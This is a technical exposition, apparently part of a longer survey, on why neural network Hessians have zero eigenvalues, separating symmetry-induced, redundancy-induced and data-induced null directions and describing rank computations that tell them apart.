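Duplicating a unit in a trained network is an easy way to produce these directions. If two copies with outgoing weights γa and (1 − γ)a replace a tanh unit with outgoing weight a, the network computes the same function for every γ. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) builds on Fukumizu and Amari's theorem that a critical point of the smaller network becomes a line of critical points with equal loss in the larger one. In the two-unit example, this line runs along (1,−1,0,0), so that direction is an exact null direction of H even if errors remain.

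The input-weight direction keeps its zero in G but generally loses it in H. Its second-order effect on the output, multiplied by the remaining errors, gives the curvature

γ(1 − γ)·a³·κ,

where κ is the average of the error times x²·tanh″(wx). The factor γ(1 − γ) is positive between 0 and 1 and negative outside that interval. If κ is not zero, the direction curves upward on one part of the line and downward on the other. With several inputs, a matrix takes the place of κ and may have eigenvalues of both signs. The part of the line where no Hessian eigenvalue is negative can then lie between γ = 0 and γ = 1, lie outside that interval, or not exist.

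If the loss curves downward along a direction added by splitting a unit, training can escape along that direction, which the smaller network did not have. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes splitting a unit as a local mechanism by which extra width can make bad regions of the loss easier to escape. Some methods for growing networks split units for this reason.

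Deeper networks behave similarly. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that adding k units to a fully connected network can turn one critical point into a k-dimensional flat set of critical points, provided no layer's weight matrix is entirely zero. Each added unit therefore adds at least one direction along which the loss is constant.

*A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) proves that every redundant setting lies on a line of settings that compute the same function, so without regularization it can never be a strict local minimum. If the network has one output and no silent units, and one point on the line is critical, every point on it is. In the two-unit example, the gradient for a copy's input weight is its outgoing weight times a factor that both copies share. If the outgoing weight is nonzero and the gradient is zero,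 the shared factor must be zero, and it stays zero along the line. A silent unit's outgoing weight is zero, so the gradient for its input weight can vanish even when the shared factor is nonzero. This happens in the three-parameter model at (0,1,0), where moving along b2 leaves the loss unchanged but makes the gradient nonzero.

### Dependent features without duplicates

Units can also be redundant together when no two of them are alike. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the six units

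ReLU(x1), ReLU(−x1), ReLU(x2), ReLU(−x2), ReLU(x1 + x2), ReLU(−x1 − x2)

satisfy a linear relation. The first pair can produce x1, the next pair x2, and the last pair their sum. Changing the six outgoing weights by t, −t, t, −t, −t and t therefore adds t(x1 + x2 − (x1 + x2)) = 0 to the output. This direction is level, and it is not a rescaling because it leaves all the incoming weights alone. A search for silent or duplicated units would miss it, whereas the rank of the Jacobian on a rich set of inputs would reveal it.

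### Bottlenecks in linear networks

In the examples so far, redundancy requires a special relation among the parameters, but a linear network can have it at almost every parameter setting. For a linear network with N inputs, M hidden units and C outputs, where N > M > C, Kühn and Rosenow report (N − M)(M − C) null directions in addition to the M² that come from inserting a matrix and its inverse between the layers. This leaves NC nonzero eigenvalues.

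The smallest example has three inputs, two hidden units h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and one output h1 + h2. Adding t·x3 to h1 and subtracting it from h2 changes both hidden units but not the output. The inserted-matrix group cannot produce this change, because it only replaces h1 and h2 with linear combinations of the two, and neither contains x3. Of the eight parameter directions, four are tangent to the orbit, one is an extra null direction, and three can have nonzero eigenvalues.

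The same reasoning explains the general count. With M hidden units and C outputs, N − M independent input directions do not affect the hidden units, and M − C independent combinations of hidden units do not affect the outputs. Feeding any of these input directions into any of these combinations therefore leaves the outputs unchanged. With 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 10 outputs, there are 2,000 of these extra null directions, compared with 2,500 inserted-matrix directions and 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues.

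Under the definition at the start of this section, the extra directions are redundancy-induced because they lie outside the orbit of the inserted-matrix group. However, a larger symmetry group generates them. In the small network, let u and v be the outgoing weights of h1 and h2. Adding −v·t·x3 to h1 and u·t·x3 to h2 changes the output by −uvt·x3 + vut·x3 = 0, for any u and v. The transformation leaves u and v unchanged, so applying it with t and then with s is the same as applying it once with t + s. It is therefore a continuous symmetry, defined at every parameter setting, and its generator gives the missing direction. Kühn and Rosenow count all M² + (N − M)(M − C) directions as invariances of the architecture.

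### ReLU units that never switch off

ReLU networks raise the same difficulty, but only in parts of their parameter space. Arjevani analyses a network with d inputs, two hidden layers of d ReLU units each and one output, where d is at least 4. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sum of the positive parts of the input's coordinates. At a family of global minimizers, the Hessian has at least d(d + 2) zero eigenvalues. Only 2d of these come from rescalings, and the other d² come from what Arjevani calls transverse directions, which leave the rescaling orbit but along which the loss can still stay constant. For d = 4, the network has 45 parameters and the Hessian has 24 zero eigenvalues, 8 from rescalings and 16 from transverse directions.

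These zeros arise because, at the minimizers, the second-layer units are active on every input and therefore act as linear units. Their incoming weights and biases are all positive, and the first layer sends them only non-negative values. Let W2 and b2 be their incoming weights and biases, and let W3 and b3 be the output weights and bias. The output depends on these d² + 2d + 1 parameters only through the d entries of W3·W2 and the number W3·b2 + b3. These are d + 1 quantities, which leaves d² + d null directions. Rescaling the second-layer units accounts for d of them, and the other d² are transverse. Rescaling the first-layer units adds d more, for a total of d² + 2d.

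Arjevani considers minimizers at which some, but not all, of the second-layer units have negative incoming weights and biases, so these units are permanently off. The kernel, the set of all null directions, still has dimension d(d + 2), because the output depends on the same d + 1 numbers.

The transverse directions also remain in the kernel before training has converged, when the rescaling directions usually do not. At almost every setting with positive W2 and b2, whether critical or not, the full Hessian has at least d(d − 1) zero eigenvalues (12 for d = 4) for any loss and any data distribution, and generically all of them are transverse. The changes to W2 and b2 that W3 cancels form a flat space of dimension d² − 1 on which the loss is locally constant, whereas a rescaling orbit is curved. The Hessian maps these changes only to changes in W3, and the image has dimension at most d − 1,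 so at least d² − 1 − (d − 1) = d(d − 1) independent directions are null. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation of similar shape, removes the transverse directions from the kernel.

Here too, whether the d² transverse directions are symmetries depends on the group. While the second layer stays active, W2 and W3 form a linear pair, so inserting matrices between them and shifting their biases leaves the function unchanged. These transformations have d² + d generators, which account for every null direction in the last two layers, so a group that includes them would leave no transverse directions. But they preserve the function only while the units stay active, so they are not symmetries of the whole parameter space. The theorem of Deng and colleagues does not exclude them, because it covers only quasianalytic maps of the whole space.

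### Drawing the border without choosing a group

The number of symmetry-induced zeros can also be defined without choosing a group, as the generic dimension of a parameter setting's fibre, which is the set of all settings that compute the same function. This dimension equals the number of parameters minus the largest rank the Jacobian can reach over all settings and inputs. Any additional null directions in K then count as redundancy.

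| Setting | Null on every input | Tangent to the orbit | Generic fibre dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-parameter model at (2,1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-parameter model at (0,1,0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two tanh units with w1 = w2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units, 1 output | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Arjevani's minimizers with d = 4 | 24 | 8 | 8 |

The orbits in the table come from rescalings for the three-parameter model and the ReLU network, and from inserted matrices for the linear network. The two counts disagree only for the linear network, where the fibre dimension includes the extra direction.

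For ReLU networks with at least two units in the input layer and in each hidden layer, they agree because rescalings account for the whole generic fibre dimension, by Grillo and Montúfar's theorem. In Arjevani's network with d = 4, the Jacobian can reach rank 45 − 8 = 37, but its rank at the minimizers is only 21.

The proof recovers the weights from the shape of the function. A ReLU network computes flat pieces joined along creases, where some unit switches on or off. A deeper unit's crease bends where it crosses an earlier unit's crease, so the bends show the order of the layers. The change in slope across a crease gives information about the weights. Grillo and Montúfar construct, layer by layer, parameter settings at which every crease is visible in the output and the creases of neighbouring layers cross. These properties survive small changes to the parameters, so they hold throughout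 an open region. Exceptional settings might still compute some of the same functions, but they form a set of lower dimension and cannot match every function from that region. Removing the settings whose functions they do match leaves an open set of settings whose fibres contain only rescalings and reorderings.

The theorem does not imply that most settings are like this. In a linear or tanh network, the Jacobian reaches its largest rank at almost every setting. In a ReLU network, its rank can be lower throughout open regions, including the one where Arjevani's second layer is always active. "Generic" therefore has to mean "smallest possible" here, not "typical". Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of settings at which no smaller network of the same depth computes the function, yet the fibre still contains a continuous family of settings beyond those produced by rescaling.

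The fibre dimension is also only a number, while a group determines particular directions. When all three parameters of the small model are zero, every direction is null on every input. The generic fibre dimension is 1, but nothing singles out one of the three directions as the symmetry. Under the rescaling group, the orbit is a single point, so all three directions are redundancy-induced. A count of symmetry-induced zeros should therefore be reported with the group used.

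Neither choice changes which directions belong to K. A direction outside K changes the output on at least one possible input, and adding that input to the training set would make the curvature of G along that direction positive.

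## Zero eigenvalues caused by the data

A null direction of the Gauss–Newton matrix G is data-induced if, to first order, it changes no training output but changes the output on some other input. The number of data-induced zeros is the Jacobian's largest possible rank at the current parameters, over all sets of inputs, minus its rank on the training inputs. In the three-parameter model at (2,1,0), the largest rank is 2 and the single training input (1,0) gives rank 1, so there is one data-induced zero.

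This number is a count of dimensions and doesn't identify which eigenvectors are data-induced. With the single input (1,0), every combination of (2,−1,0) and (0,0,1) has eigenvalue zero, so an eigenvalue solver may return any two perpendicular vectors in the plane they span. Only multiples of (2,−1,0) have eigenvalue zero for every input, so all other directions in the plane, including (2,−1,1), are data-induced.

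### The rank bound

Each training example adds at most C to the rank of G, where C is the number of network outputs. The example with input xᵢ contributes JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ/N to G, where Jᵢ is the network's Jacobian on xᵢ and has C rows. Aᵢ is the C × C matrix of second derivatives of the example's loss with respect to the outputs, which is the identity for squared loss. *ViViT* (Dangel, Tatzel and Hennig, 2021) splits Aᵢ into C matrices of rank one, each of which adds at most one to the rank of G. The rank of G is therefore at most NC for N examples, so a network with M parameters has at least M − NC null directions. The paper also shows that G has the same nonzero eigenvalues as an NC × NC matrix, so computing the exact spectrum takes little computation for a small batch.

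Because of softmax's shift symmetry, Aᵢ maps the vector of ones to zero, so its rank is at most C − 1 and the bound drops to N(C − 1). Singh and colleagues therefore reduce the number of outputs by one in their rank formulas for linear networks, and the corrected formulas matched the measured ranks exactly on three image datasets.

Kühn and Rosenow's ReLU classifier has 410,880 parameters and 10 classes. With 10,000 training examples, N(C − 1) is 90,000, so G would have rank at most 90,000 and at least 320,880 zero eigenvalues. This total includes the 384 zeros from rescaling and softmax, so at least 320,496 would have another cause. With 50,000 examples, N(C − 1) is 450,000, which exceeds the number of parameters. The bound then no longer guarantees any zeros, but the 384 symmetry zeros remain.

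The bound can be far above the true rank. A linear network with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 50, 20, 20 and 20 units, and 10 outputs has 5,200 weights. Singh and colleagues used these layer widths in tests on shrunken images. Their formula gives G a rank of 10r, where r is the number of independent directions that the inputs span. With 20 linearly independent inputs, the rank is 200, which equals the bound. With 100 examples, the bound is 1,000, but r cannot exceed 64, so the rank cannot exceed 640. The other 4,560 directions are null on every input. With 20 examples, G therefore has 5,000 zero eigenvalues, of which 4,560 come from these directions and 440 are caused by the data.

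### Too few examples, or inputs that never vary

Suppose the training inputs are drawn from some distribution, and v is a data-induced direction. If J(x)v is nonzero for some fraction of the inputs from that distribution, the training set is too small, and more samples will eventually remove the zero eigenvalue. If J(x)v is zero for every input the distribution can produce, only an input from outside the distribution can remove it. The Hessian is the same in both cases. In the three-parameter model, for example, we cannot tell from a training set containing only (1,0) whether x2 is always zero or just happened to be zero in that sample.

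Image datasets often contain pixels that never vary. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, some pixels near the border are black in every image (Izmailov et al., 2021, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*). A weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero. The paper's fully connected network has 256 units in its first hidden layer, so each such pixel adds 256 null directions. Collecting more digits of the same kind would not remove them.

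A constant nonzero input can also cause a zero eigenvalue. If x2 always equals 3, raising its weight by t and lowering the unit's bias by 3t does not change the unit's output on any training input. Izmailov and colleagues extend the argument to any linear relation that all the training inputs satisfy. In a convolutional network, each weight acts at many positions, so a black border pixel does not necessarily leave any weight unused. The relation must hold among the pixels of every patch the filter covers.

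If the inputs span only r of their d dimensions, a first layer of h units has h(d − r) null directions of this kind. For ReLU networks without inactive units, Singh and colleagues found that the rank of G never exceeded the number of parameters minus h(d − r) minus the number of hidden units. The last term counts one zero eigenvalue per hidden unit, caused by rescaling symmetry. Once the examples span all r dimensions, more data from the same distribution would change neither term.

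Training inputs can also vary in every coordinate and still miss a region where the network behaves differently. Grigsby and colleagues study the network

ReLU(ReLU(2x − 5) + ReLU(4 − x) + 1),

which has seven parameters and two rescaling symmetries. Its output follows a different straight line below x = 2.5, between 2.5 and 4, and above 4. Two inputs from a region contribute as much to the rank as any larger number from the same region.

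| Regions with at least two training inputs | Rank of G | Data-induced zeros |
|---|---|---|
| below 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| below 2.5, and 2.5 to 4 | 4 | 1 |
| all three | 5 | 0 |

Even a million inputs would leave three data-induced zeros if they were all below 2.5. When only one data-induced direction remains, because there are no inputs above 4, it raises the output bias and lowers the bias of the unit ReLU(4 − x) by the same amount. These changes cancel wherever that unit is active, so only the outputs for x > 4 change.

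Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025), in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, removed both kinds of data shortage by computing the Hessian of the expected loss for normally distributed inputs, which reach every region. They computed it at parameter values where one network exactly reproduces another with the same architecture. With the error function as activation, a smooth curve similar to tanh, the Hessian always had full rank. With a linear hidden layer and one output, it had only as many nonzero eigenvalues as the network had inputs. Because no data were missing, all its zero eigenvalues belong to directions that are null on every input.

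*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives conditions under which a network's outputs on a finite sample determine its parameters locally, up to rescaling. One application is to attacks that try to copy a network by querying it, where the attacker can choose inputs that the training distribution never produces.

### Inputs that vary only slightly

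An input that barely varies produces a small but nonzero eigenvalue. The simplest case is linear regression, f(x) = w·x, where the Jacobian is the data matrix, as Chen and Moore (2025) note in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*. The Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over the examples, which is the covariance matrix of the inputs if their mean is zero. Its eigenvalue along a unit eigenvector u is the average of (u·x)², which shrinks smoothly as the inputs vary less along u and reaches zero only when they do not vary at all.

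With training inputs (1,s) and (1,−s), both labelled 2, the three-parameter model at (2,1,0) fits the data exactly, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 5, 4s² and 0. The zero eigenvalue comes from the rescaling symmetry and is exactly zero for every s. The middle eigenvalue is 0.04 for s = 0.1, but for s = 0.001 it is 0.000004, less than a millionth of the largest, so a numerical threshold could easily count it as zero.

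Real spectra may have no natural place for such a threshold. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) predicts exact zeros when parameters outnumber examples, but it reports measured eigenvalues for a network with about 270,000 parameters that are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. In such a spectrum, no gap separates the directions that the data barely constrain from those they do not constrain at all.

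### The surface of exact fits

In the three-parameter model, fitting the single example exactly requires only a·b1 = 2. The parameter b2 is free, so the exact fits form a two-dimensional surface in the three-dimensional parameter space. Each example imposes one equation per output, and each independent equation removes one dimension.

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proves a general version for smooth activations, squared loss and more parameters (M) than examples (N). For a network with one output, the set of exact fits is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension M − N, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. With C outputs, the dimension is M − NC. For the single-output case, the proof treats the training outputs as a map from parameters to N numbers. By Sard's theorem, for almost every choice of labels, the training Jacobian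 has linearly independent rows wherever the network fits the labels exactly. The implicit function theorem then shows that the exact fits, if any exist, form a smooth surface. At each point on this surface, the Hessian has N positive eigenvalues and M − N zero eigenvalues.

The null directions are exactly the directions tangent to this surface. Each is a level direction because some curve on the surface is tangent to it, and the training loss stays at zero along that curve. This holds for both data-induced and symmetry-induced directions, so constant training loss along a curve does not imply a symmetry. For example, the path (2eᵗ, e⁻ᵗ, t) starts at (2,1,0) and fits the training example (1,0) exactly for every t, but the output on (0,1) is 2teᵗ, which changes along the path.

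In a large network, the surface of exact fits can have far more dimensions than the orbits inside it. If Kühn and Rosenow's classifier used squared loss and fitted 10,000 examples exactly at a point where the Jacobian had full row rank, the surface would have 310,880 dimensions near that point, compared with 256 for the rescaling orbits.

The two identical tanh units in the previous section had a null direction that was not level. The theorem does not apply to them because their Jacobian has rank 2 on four examples, so its rows are dependent. The labels were also exceptional, because a one-unit network could produce them, and a small random change to them would make an exact fit with identical units impossible.

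Whether the rows are independent depends on both the data and the network. In linear regression, they are independent exactly when the inputs are. Chen and Moore show that a nonlinear network can have independent rows even when its inputs are linearly dependent. A network can also make the rows dependent by discarding information, as the online essay *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* describes. If several inputs produce the same activations in some layer, the network's outputs on those inputs have the same derivatives with respect to all later parameters, so only the derivatives with respect to earlier parameters can keep the rows independent.

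As examples are added, the surface of exact fits shrinks towards the parameter settings that compute a single function. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes the limit for networks with one hidden layer and a suitable smooth activation. With infinitely many examples covering the whole input space, and h more units than the target function needs, the exact fits form a connected union of flat sets, each of dimension at least h. These dimensions come from the surplus units, so more data cannot remove them.

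### Predictions on other inputs

Unlike moving along an orbit, which changes no prediction, moving along a data-induced direction changes predictions away from the training set. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) uses these changes to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are. Its method pushes the parameters away from a trained setting and applies friction until they come to rest at another minimum. For a network fitted to 7 points, the functions sampled this way passed through all 7 but differed elsewhere.

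In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) instead choose random parameter changes from the null space of G. These changes preserve every training prediction of the linearized network exactly. The paper applies the method to vision transformers with 28 million parameters. Some of this literature calls such changes reparameterizations. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024), for example, uses the word for the null directions of a linearized network's training Jacobian. Because the null space also contains data-induced directions, which change predictions on new inputs, the word wrongly suggests that every null direction is a symmetry.

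The training data do not determine where a network ends up along an unused direction. Without regularization, a weight attached to a permanently black pixel has zero gradient throughout training, so it keeps its initial value. Weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Izmailov and colleagues compared networks trained with weight decay to Bayesian averages, which combine the predictions of many parameter settings sampled according to their fit to the data and a prior distribution. Since the fit does not depend on the weights attached to permanently black pixels, their sampled values were random draws from the prior.

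The difference appeared when Izmailov and colleagues made the unused inputs vary. On MNIST, they added noise along the 50 input directions with the least variance in the training data. Accuracy fell for the Bayesian average but hardly at all for the network trained with weight decay. Noise along the 50 directions with the most variance affected both about equally. Some of the low-variance directions were exactly constant in the training data and others were nearly constant. In both cases, the data constrained the weights only slightly more than the prior alone.

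### The residual term

If errors remain, the residual term can turn a data-induced zero of G into a nonzero eigenvalue of H, even at a critical point. A symmetry-induced zero remains a zero eigenvalue of H at every critical point of the unregularized loss, whatever the errors are.

The two-parameter model f(x) = sin(a·b·x) can have both kinds of zero eigenvalue. Let a = 1 and b = π/2, and train on the input 1 with label 2. The output is 1, the maximum of the sine, so the error of −1 cannot shrink further. Both derivatives of the output are zero there, so G has two zero eigenvalues. One is symmetry-induced, with the rescaling generator (1, −π/2) as its direction. The other is data-induced, because its direction (π/2, 1) changes the product a·b and therefore the output on the input 2.

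The residual term distinguishes the generator from the data-induced direction. In H, the generator still has eigenvalue 0, while the data-induced direction has eigenvalue 1 + π²/4, or about 3.47. Changing the label to 0 reverses the sign of the error and makes this eigenvalue about −3.47. With label 1, both eigenvalues are zero because the fit is exact and the only row of the Jacobian is zero, but the loss still rises as the fourth power of distance along the data-induced direction.

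The residual term can lift these zeros at a critical point only if the Jacobian rows are linearly dependent. For one output and squared loss, the gradient is the average of the rows weighted by the errors. If the rows are independent, the gradient can be zero only when every error is zero, and the residual term then vanishes. A network with independent rows and nonzero errors has therefore not reached a critical point of the training loss, so its symmetry-induced zeros are no longer guaranteed either.

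Singh and colleagues give a rank formula for linear networks at random initialization that shows how large this effect can be. For the network with 5,200 weights, when the inputs span all 64 dimensions, G has rank 640 and H has rank 2,440. G then has no data-induced zeros, so the 1,800 zeros that the residual term removed belonged to directions that were null on every input. When they trained a linear network to reproduce another, the rank of H fell towards that of G as the errors disappeared.

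A data-induced zero eigenvalue can remain zero even when the model does not fit every label exactly. In the three-parameter model, the residual term contains only the average of the error times x1 and the average of the error times x2. The derivatives of the loss with respect to b1 and b2 are these averages multiplied by a, so the residual term vanishes at every critical point where a is not zero. For example, if the input (1,0) appears twice, with labels 1.9 and 2.1, the point (2,1,0) is critical and the eigenvalues are still 5, 0 and 0.

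A first-layer weight whose input is zero in every training example gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue at any parameter setting, because the training loss does not depend on that weight. This is why changing the label of the single input (1,0) from 2 to 2.1 removed the rescaling zero but not the data-induced zero in the b2 direction. A zero eigenvalue also persists at any parameter setting when changes to a first-layer unit's weights and bias can be combined so that they cancel on every training input.

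If a ReLU unit is strictly inactive on all training inputs, small changes to its parameters leave it inactive and don't affect any training output. All the corresponding eigenvalues of H are therefore zero, regardless of the errors. This is no longer guaranteed once a larger change activates the unit on a training example.

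## Tests that tell the sources apart

We can find where a Hessian's zero eigenvalues come from by keeping the parameters fixed and computing the rank of the Jacobian on several sets of inputs. The eigenvalues of a single Hessian are not enough to identify the source. Another test is to keep the inputs fixed and add weight decay to the loss, which gives different kinds of null direction different curvatures.

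### Nested null spaces

Let K again be the set of directions that change no output on any possible input. It contains the orbit directions. If a direction only has to be null on inputs that the data distribution can produce, more directions may qualify, and if it only has to be null on the training inputs, still more may. At any parameter setting, therefore,

orbit directions ⊆ K ⊆ null on the distribution ⊆ null on the training inputs.

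Suppose the network has M parameters and its orbit has dimension s. Let r_all be the Jacobian's largest possible rank on any inputs, r_dist its largest possible rank on inputs from the distribution, and r_train its rank on the training inputs. Subtracting the dimensions of neighbouring sets gives four counts.

| Source of the zeros | Number | What removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | s | nothing, while the fit is exact |
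| Redundancy | M − s − r_all | usually, other parameter values |
| Input distribution | r_all − r_dist | inputs of a new kind |
| Sample size | r_dist − r_train | more inputs of the same kind |

The counts add up to M − r_train, which for squared loss is the number of zero eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix G. The data-induced zeros are those in the last two rows.

The three-parameter model at (2,1,0) with the single training input (1,0) has one zero eigenvalue from rescaling and one induced by the data. The data-induced zero belongs in the sample-size row if x2 varies in the distribution (r_dist = 2) and in the input-distribution row if x2 is always zero (r_dist = 1). At (0,1,0) with the single training input (0,1), the Jacobian row is zero, so all three directions are null. If both coordinates vary in the distribution, one of these zeros comes from rescaling, one from redundancy and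 one from the sample size.

For a linear network, the rule needs no numerical work. Kühn and Rosenow removed the ReLUs from their trained image classifier, which turned it into a single linear map from 3,072 inputs to 10 logits. After softmax, the output depends on only 9 × 3,072 = 27,648 independent quantities, which leaves the 383,232 null directions mentioned earlier. They then set the variance of all but 100 input directions to zero. This lowers the rank to 9 × 100 = 900 and adds 26,748 data-induced null directions. In the real images, the remaining input directions have small but nonzero variance, so the corresponding eigenvalues are also small but nonzero.

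### Computing the ranks

The first step is to build the generators, which in a ReLU network are the rescaling directions, one for each hidden unit. A weight w that connects two hidden units appears in both of their generators with opposite signs and contributes −w² to the dot product, so generators in neighbouring layers are usually not perpendicular. A QR decomposition identifies any generators that are zero or linearly dependent on the others and converts the remaining s into perpendicular unit vectors.

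For two linear layers with weight matrices W1 and W2, Kühn and Rosenow avoid this step by building each generator from a matrix A = v·uᵀ, where u is a left singular vector of W1 and v is a right singular vector of W2. Generators built from different pairs are perpendicular. The squared length of each generator is the sum of the squares of the singular values for u and v, so a generator is zero only if both singular values are zero.

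Multiplying the Jacobian by each generator is a quick check, because the result should be zero on any input, up to rounding. It catches sign errors and some less obvious mistakes. For example, the scale generator for batch normalization is valid only in training mode, when the layer divides by the current batch's standard deviation. After training, the layer divides by a stored value, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a constant changes the output.

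The second step computes the Jacobian on the training inputs, with one backward pass per output per example, and finds its rank from its singular values. The third step adds fresh inputs from the same source, such as held-out images, to the training inputs until the rank stops rising. Because the training inputs are kept, the exact rank cannot fall. The fourth step adds synthetic inputs, such as random noise, which can reach regions that no real input does.

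Most of the computation goes into finding the Jacobian's rank. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 units and 10 outputs has 25,720 parameters and 90 rescaling generators. Making the generators perpendicular takes only about 2 × 10⁸ multiplications. With 6,000 training images, the Jacobian has 60,000 rows and 1.5 billion entries, which fill 12 GB in double precision. Finding its singular values takes on the order of 4 × 10¹³ multiplications. For Kühn and Rosenow's classifier with 50,000 images, the Jacobian would fill about 1.6 TB. Instead of computing its rank, they measure how much the leading Hessian eigenvectors overlap with a predicted null space.

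Classifying one direction takes much less computation than counting them all. Computing the derivative of the outputs along a direction v takes little more computation than running the network and does not require storing the Jacobian. An eigenvalue solver may return a mixture of symmetry-induced and data-induced directions, so the orbit component of v must be subtracted first. In the three-parameter model at (2,1,0), for instance, subtracting the orbit component of (2,−1,1) leaves (0,0,1). The derivative along this remainder is 0 on the training input (1,0) and 2 on the input (0,1), so the remainder is data-induced.

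Bona-Pellissier and colleagues instead remove the rescaling symmetry by holding some weights constant. In the three-parameter model, fixing a = 2 leaves b1 and b2 free, and an input (x1, x2) gives the Jacobian row (2·x1, 2·x2). The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) give two independent rows, so the outputs on these inputs determine b1 and b2. Checking their conditions for deep ReLU networks, from the previous section, requires only backpropagation and computing matrix ranks.

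### When to stop adding inputs

A rank that has stopped rising may still be below its maximum. Grigsby and colleagues call the rank on a finite set of inputs the batch functional dimension, and they call a set decisive if it reaches the functional dimension. Their seven-parameter network has functional dimension 5 at the setting described in the previous section, but only 2 at some others. One of these is

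f(x) = ReLU(−ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1) − 1),

which is zero up to x = 2 and equals x − 2 beyond it.

Every input below 2 gives this network a Jacobian row of zeros. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, about 2.3% exceed 2, so 50 random inputs leave the rank at zero with probability 32%. Stopping there would give seven null directions, two from rescaling and apparently five from redundancy. Two different inputs above 2 raise the rank to 2, which leaves three redundancy-induced directions. The unit ReLU(−x − 1) accounts for two of them. It is not dead, since it is active below −1, but its contribution there is negative and the output ReLU removes it.

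Bona-Pellissier and colleagues have also bounded the risk of stopping too early when random inputs can fall anywhere in the input space. For fixed parameters, that space divides into regions in which the same hidden units are active. Let p be the probability of the least likely region. If n* well-chosen inputs are enough to reach the maximum rank, then n random inputs fail to reach it with probability at most 4/(np), provided n is at least 2n*/p. With p = 0.001 and n* = 5,000, this condition requires at least ten million inputs. A deep network can have far less likely regions, so the required number of inputs is often impractical. A practical alternative is to check whether the rank keeps rising on several different kinds of input.

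Apart from rounding, a finite set of inputs can only underestimate r_all, so the redundancy count is an upper estimate. Underestimating r_dist moves zeros from the sample-size count to the distribution count. Using too few extra inputs can therefore assign zeros to the wrong source, but it doesn't change the total number of null directions, which depends only on r_train.

### Choosing the rank threshold

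Numerical software computes the rank of a matrix by counting the singular values above a threshold. NumPy's default threshold is the largest singular value times the larger dimension of the matrix times the machine precision. For a matrix with 60,000 rows, this is about 10⁻¹¹ of the largest singular value in double precision but 0.7% of it in single precision, the usual format for training networks. A single-precision calculation can therefore classify many weakly constrained directions as null.

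The eigenvalues of G are the squared singular values of the Jacobian, divided by the number of examples, so a threshold of 10⁻⁶ for singular values corresponds to 10⁻¹² for eigenvalues. Forming G first saves memory, since G has M² entries regardless of the number of inputs, but it loses about half the available digits. For example, in the three-parameter model at (2,1,0) with the inputs (1,1) and (1,1.000000001), the two Jacobian rows differ by 2 × 10⁻⁹ in one entry. Double precision can represent this difference, and the computed rank of the Jacobian is 2. The second-largest eigenvalue of G is about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ times the largest, which is smaller than the rounding error, so G appears to have rank 1.

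The numerical rank can also change along an orbit, although the exact rank cannot. The settings (2, 1, 0) and (0.0002, 10000, 0) compute the same function. On the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two singular values are similar in size at the first setting, but at the second, the smaller is 2 × 10⁻⁸ times the larger. A rank computation in single precision then returns 1 instead of 2. Rescaling each hidden unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length prevents this error without changing the function.

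The generators' singular values should be exactly zero, so their computed values show how large the rounding errors are. A suitable threshold lies above those values and, if possible, inside a gap in the spectrum. If the number of zeros changes substantially as the threshold moves over several powers of ten, the data constrain some directions only weakly, and no single number describes the network well.

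### Ranks of a network trained on handwritten digits

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues measured these ranks for the network with 25,720 parameters described above. They trained it for 3,000 epochs on 6,000 MNIST images and periodically computed the rank on the training images, on 20,000 other MNIST images and on 20,000 inputs of Gaussian noise. The 90 rescalings limit the rank to at most 25,630. On noise, the rank started at this limit and ended at 24,769.

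The difference, 861, is an upper estimate of the number of redundancy-induced zeros, because other inputs might have raised the rank further. Each first-layer unit has 815 parameters (784 incoming weights, a bias and 30 outgoing weights). If, for example, one unit stayed inactive on all 20,000 noise inputs, the rank would fall by 814, since the limit of 25,630 already excludes the remaining direction, the unit's rescaling. Those 814 zeros would be data-induced, because some other input would activate the unit. Nonzero singular values below the threshold could also inflate the estimate.

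The rank was lower on real images than on noise, and lowest on the training images. The rank on the training images fell throughout training, even though the network classified all of them correctly from epoch 120 onwards. The rank on the other images fell more slowly. Under the counting rule, the gap in rank between noise and unseen images estimates the number of zeros caused by the input distribution, and the gap between unseen and training images estimates the number caused by the sample size.

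However, that second gap may have two causes. There were more than three times as many unseen images as training images, and the network had adapted to the training images. Computing the rank on 6,000 unseen images would separate the two.

These ranks are for the Jacobian of the logits. With 30 units in the last hidden layer, softmax can add as many as 31 null directions to G. To count the zeros of G for cross-entropy directly, one can average each example's ten Jacobian rows and subtract that average from each row before computing the rank. This removes the shift common to all ten logits.

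#### Wider networks

In another experiment, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues varied the width of the three hidden layers from 1 to 85 units, giving networks with 809 to 82,205 parameters. On 40,000 noise inputs, the rank was nearly always the maximum that rescaling allows. These networks therefore had almost no redundancy-induced zeros, and nearly all the zeros that rescaling doesn't explain came from the data.

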